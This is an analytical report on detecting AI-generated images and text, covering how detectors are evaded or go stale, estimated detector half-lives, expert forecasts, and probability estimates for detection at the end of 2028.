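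A developer can also train a generator to fool a detector, as GANs do with their discriminators. Brookings warned in 2019 that publishing detectors would help people make better fakes. Training against one detector removes the artifacts that detector looks for but may leave others. Other detectors still recognised GAN images, for example. This evasion therefore threatens published detectors most. *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* (Bernabeu-Perez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla, 2024) regards any publicly released detector as compromised, and advises users to train their copy further on private data and keep the result to themselves.

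Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues also report that closed commercial models are harder to detect, but their results are mixed. A detector trained on latent diffusion images caught 98.1% of images from Midjourney v5, a closed model. For DALL·E 3, also closed, it caught 61.8% of the images in one collection and none in another. Their own detector, SuSy, whose training data included 987 DALL·E 3 images, caught 88.6% of the DALL·E 3 images in the second collection, which it had not trained on. The published version of RINE caught 2.0% of the same images.

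If a model's design is secret, researchers cannot pass photographs through its decoder, but they can still buy its pictures. A private model is a bigger problem. Hwang (2020) argued in *Deepfakes*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, that a well-funded campaign could build its own model and hold back the results until a crucial moment, so nobody could collect examples in advance.

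### Genuine photographs and human writing change too

Genuine items also change, though the argument from history treats them as fixed. Phone software now adds patterns to real photographs, and an update can change them. On the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the score needed to keep false camera matches at 5% was about seven times as high on one version of iOS 26 as on another. Loison and colleagues caution that the scenes people photographed may explain some of the difference, and each group had only two to four phones. They also cite research that found shared patterns from Adobe's editing software, so a photograph can pick one up after it leaves the camera.

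That comparison concerns matching a picture to a phone. For detectors of generated images, the best available measurement comes from the posts on X that Chrysidis and colleagues studied. If each half-year had equal numbers of real and generated pictures, RINE's accuracy and TPR imply that its FPR rose from about 26% in early 2023 to 31% in late 2025, while Gemma 3's stayed at about 31%. These figures show little drift, but the genuine pictures in the test were miscaptioned, and people who miscaption pictures often reuse old photographs, so a picture posted in 2025 may have come from a 2012 camera.

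How often detectors flag genuine pictures has depended more on where the pictures come from than on when people posted them. SuSy flagged 9.5% of the photographs in Flickr30k, a standard collection, as AI-generated, but 66.9% of 121 genuine pictures from Reddit and Flickr. The Flickr pictures in the second set all dated from before 2020, so generative processing on recent phones cannot explain most of the gap. However, Creative Bloq's *Instagram boss admits AI slop has won* reports that Meta's "AI info" label appeared on genuine photographs with minor AI retouching, though it gives no rate.

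Writing is changing as well. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied transcripts of about 280,000 talks on academic YouTube channels and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had written, so the increase may overstate how far people have adopted its vocabulary.

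Even modest imitation of AI writing makes detection harder. In the earlier example, a phrase appeared in 10% of human documents and 15% of AI documents, and an investigator needed 930 documents to judge a source with 1% errors. If people pick up the phrase until it appears in 12.5% of their own documents, the investigator needs about 4,100, even though the AI has not changed. Retraining cannot recover the lost difference, so this counts as shrinkage. People can also move the other way by dropping words they associate with chatbots.

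Published false positive rates would mostly not reflect such a change, because researchers usually use texts from before ChatGPT to be sure that humans wrote them, as Nakajima and Mizuno did with their abstracts. Those texts will give the same false positive rate in 2030 as they do now, however much students' writing changes. A test of drift would need new texts that researchers had watched people write.

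### How quickly a fixed detector loses its edge

Brookings remarked in 2019 that deepfake detection "has a half-life". The study of X makes it possible to estimate one for detectors that nobody retrains. With equal numbers of real and generated images, RINE's accuracy implies an edge of 0.483 in early 2023 and 0.081 in late 2025. If the edge shrinks by the same proportion each year, then

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(E₀ / E₁),

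where t is the time between the measurements, here about 2.5 years, and E₀ and E₁ are the two edges. For RINE this gives 2.5 × 0.693 / 1.79, or about one year.

| Detector | Edge, early 2023 | Edge, late 2025 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.0 years |
| B-Free | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1.5 years |
| Gemma 3 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 3.4 years |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3.5 years |

For B-Free and Grok, the edge is each half-year's TPR minus the FPR for the whole period, because Chrysidis and colleagues show these detectors' half-yearly accuracy only in a chart, without exact numbers.

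These half-lives are crude estimates, each based on two data points. Changing RINE's final accuracy by one percentage point moves its half-life to about 0.8 or 1.1 years. The estimates also assume a steady decline, but a detector may lose much of its edge in the month when one popular generator arrives. Most of the test images were older than Google's Gemma 3 (March 2025) and Grok 4.1 Fast (November 2025), so the half-lives of these two models partly reflect how much harder newer images are, rather than how the models aged after release.

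The estimates do show how often detectors need updating, assuming that retraining restores the full edge each time. With a half-life of one year, an operator who retrains once a year keeps 72% of the edge on average, and half of it just before each update. Retraining every three months raises the average to 92%. With Gemma's half-life, retraining once a year keeps an average of about 90%.

Text detectors seem to fail on occasional new models rather than decline steadily, so a half-life describes them poorly. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, detectors trained on a company's earlier models still worked well on 18 of 20 new ones, but missed most rewrites by the other two. If the pattern continues, an operator who updates the detector after every release will still miss most text from about one new model in ten until the next update.

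The edge still shrinks with new detectors, but apparently much more slowly. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, the newest judges had an average edge of 0.89 on the oldest writers and 0.83 on the newest. Over roughly two and a half years, that gives a half-life of about 24 years. That number is too uncertain to plan around, because one of the best judges showed almost no decline and a single change in how developers train models could end the trend. But it is more than 20 times RINE's half-life, which suggests that detectors have lost far more of their edge from not being updated than from any convergence between AI and human writing.

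Fakes are also becoming more common, which makes a detector's flags more trustworthy. The Daily Wire cites an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfake files rose from 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025. Suppose a sixteenfold rise takes the share of fakes in a collection from 1% to 14%. Before the rise, 48% of the flags from a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% were correct. After it, about 88% would be correct even if the TPR had halved to 45%, though the detector would then miss more than half of the fakes.

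### What forecasters expected

In 2019 many researchers expected detection to lose. Farid told Harwell, "We are outgunned", and estimated that 100 people worked on making fake videos for every one working on detection. Nasir Memon of New York University, who had spent 15 years on detection, thought it might never work on videos shared on WhatsApp. Brookings predicted that automated detection would probably become impossible fairly soon, and guessed that undetectable fakes would arrive within a decade, at least for simple scenes with one person and one camera. The Belfer Center's *Tech Policy Factsheet*, evidently written in late 2019 or 2020, mentions some experts' predictions of perfect deepfakes by the end of 2020.

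Hwang was more hopeful in 2020. In the NATO report he expected a "long-term stalemate", and thought popular tools would be the easiest to detect because they produce the most samples. In a report for Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, he judged that defenders could keep crude fakes "largely at bay", and that the greater danger would come from models that skilled groups built for themselves. He recommended a public "zoo" of deepfakes that anyone could use to train detectors.

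Chesney, Citron and Farid (2020), in *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, answered that defenders had struggled for decades against spam, viruses and doctored photographs. They also doubted that good detectors would be cheap and widespread enough to matter. Detection was weak at the time. Axios' *Tech's ever-growing deepfake problem* (2020) reports a result of 65% in Facebook's detection contest. If that is accuracy on an even mix of real and fake videos, the edge was 0.30.

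The prediction of perfect fakes by 2020 has clearly failed for images and text, because six years later retrained detectors still recognise the output of most generators. Brookings' guess covers another three years. Hwang was right that samples from public tools let researchers train good detectors, but pictures from Flux 2, a public tool, still reached European newsrooms in 2026. Memon's doubt also holds up well for images. Even retrained detectors lost much of their edge on pictures that Gushchin and colleagues had put through a series of mostly ordinary processing steps.

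Hwang's warning about private models is hard to judge because investigators find only the operations that leave evidence. The Russian and Iranian operators that OpenAI banned in October 2026 had used ChatGPT, but a campaign with a good private model might not appear in the record at all. The Belfer Center made the same point about perfect fakes, which no detection technique could confirm.

### What forecasters expect now

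Farid now worries more about speed than about the evidence running out. In a New York Times profile from June 2026, excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026), he was confident that he could solve almost any case. But he said that half of a typical post's effect comes within 90 seconds, and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". A slow method with a large edge can still help a court but is too late to stop a rumour.

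Farid expects detection to work better on live video calls than on files. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he explains that an impostor on a call must produce the fake in real time, while someone faking a file can work on it all day. The detector can also wait a few seconds and collect hundreds of frames from the call. Farid's company looks for traces that many generators share and that survive recompression and resizing.

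Others expect the work to shift towards proving that real pictures are real. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, writes that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate". He expects people to depend on signed records and forensic software. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, is more pessimistic about detection. According to Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he predicts that platforms will get worse at identifying AI content as it improves, and that it will be more practical to "fingerprint real media". He is not a neutral judge, because that would move much of the work from platforms like his to camera makers. However, the decline of fixed detectors on X is consistent with his view.

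Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues predict that neither generators nor detectors will ever get far ahead, because detectors trained on newer generators also recognise images from other generators better. Their evidence is thin. Detectors trained on DALL·E 3 and on Midjourney v5 and v6 caught about 61% of images from the other four sources, compared with 43–53% for detectors trained on the remaining sources. But these two detectors did better mainly because each recognised the other's images, and the same person had apparently compiled both collections. Without those results, their averages fall to about 50%, and the advantage of newer training data disappears.

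### Forecasts for four cases

The forecasts below cover four situations at the end of 2028, because a single forecast for detection would hide important differences between them. The probabilities are judgements.

Detection is easiest with the unedited output of a public generator that the detector's developers have sampled. On such output, Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors had a median edge of 0.99, and Pangram 4.1 had an edge of 0.97 in the test by Desai and colleagues. There is about an 85% chance that an updated detector will still have an edge above 0.9 on most popular generators. The main risk is that developers start training chatbots to write less recognisably, or that image decoders improve until FLUX.2 Klein's low scores become normal. At RINE's rate, a detector that nobody updates would lose about three quarters of its edge in those two years.

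A single recompressed image of unknown origin is much harder to classify. The best retrained detector on Gushchin and colleagues' processed pictures had an AUC of 0.752. If its scores for real and fake pictures follow bell curves of equal width, its largest possible edge is about 0.37, and at an FPR of 1% it catches only about 9% of fakes. People do about as well on comparable material: ten volunteers who judged realistic online pictures for Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues had an average edge of 0.42. Better detection networks may raise the edge and better generators will lower it, so there is about a 70% chance that it stays between 0.2 and 0.5. An edge of that size is enough to decide which picture to check first but far too small to label one as fake.

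The number of words limits how well a detector can classify a single short text. If a detector catches 95% of 400-word AI texts at an FPR of 1%, and every word adds the same amount of independent evidence, it would catch only about 18% of 50-word AI texts at the same FPR. Better detectors can extract more evidence from each word, but a message like "Thanks, that works for me" has the same words whether a person or a chatbot writes it. There is about a 90% probability that a flag on a single short message will still be too weak to support an accusation in 2028. The flag would be even weaker if people imitated chatbots' vocabulary.

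Detection is most durable when investigators have thousands of items from one operation, because small differences add up. In late 2025, RINE flagged about 39% of generated pictures and 31% of genuine ones, and even that gap would be useful here. Among 1,000 pictures, it would flag about 393 if all were generated and 313 if all were genuine, with a standard deviation of about 15 in each case. A cut-off of 353 would misclassify either collection less than 1% of the time. There is about a 90% chance that investigators with an updated detector will still be able to recognise a large collection of mostly generated material.

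The calculation depends on knowing how often the detector flags genuine pictures of the same kind. FreqNet's false-positive rate differed so much between two test sets that a similar error here would hide a difference of eight percentage points. Investigators therefore need a comparison group, such as accounts that post similar photographs from similar phones. The method also requires that the operation rely mainly on generators, whereas the Russian research centre in Latin America published mostly the work of its human employees.
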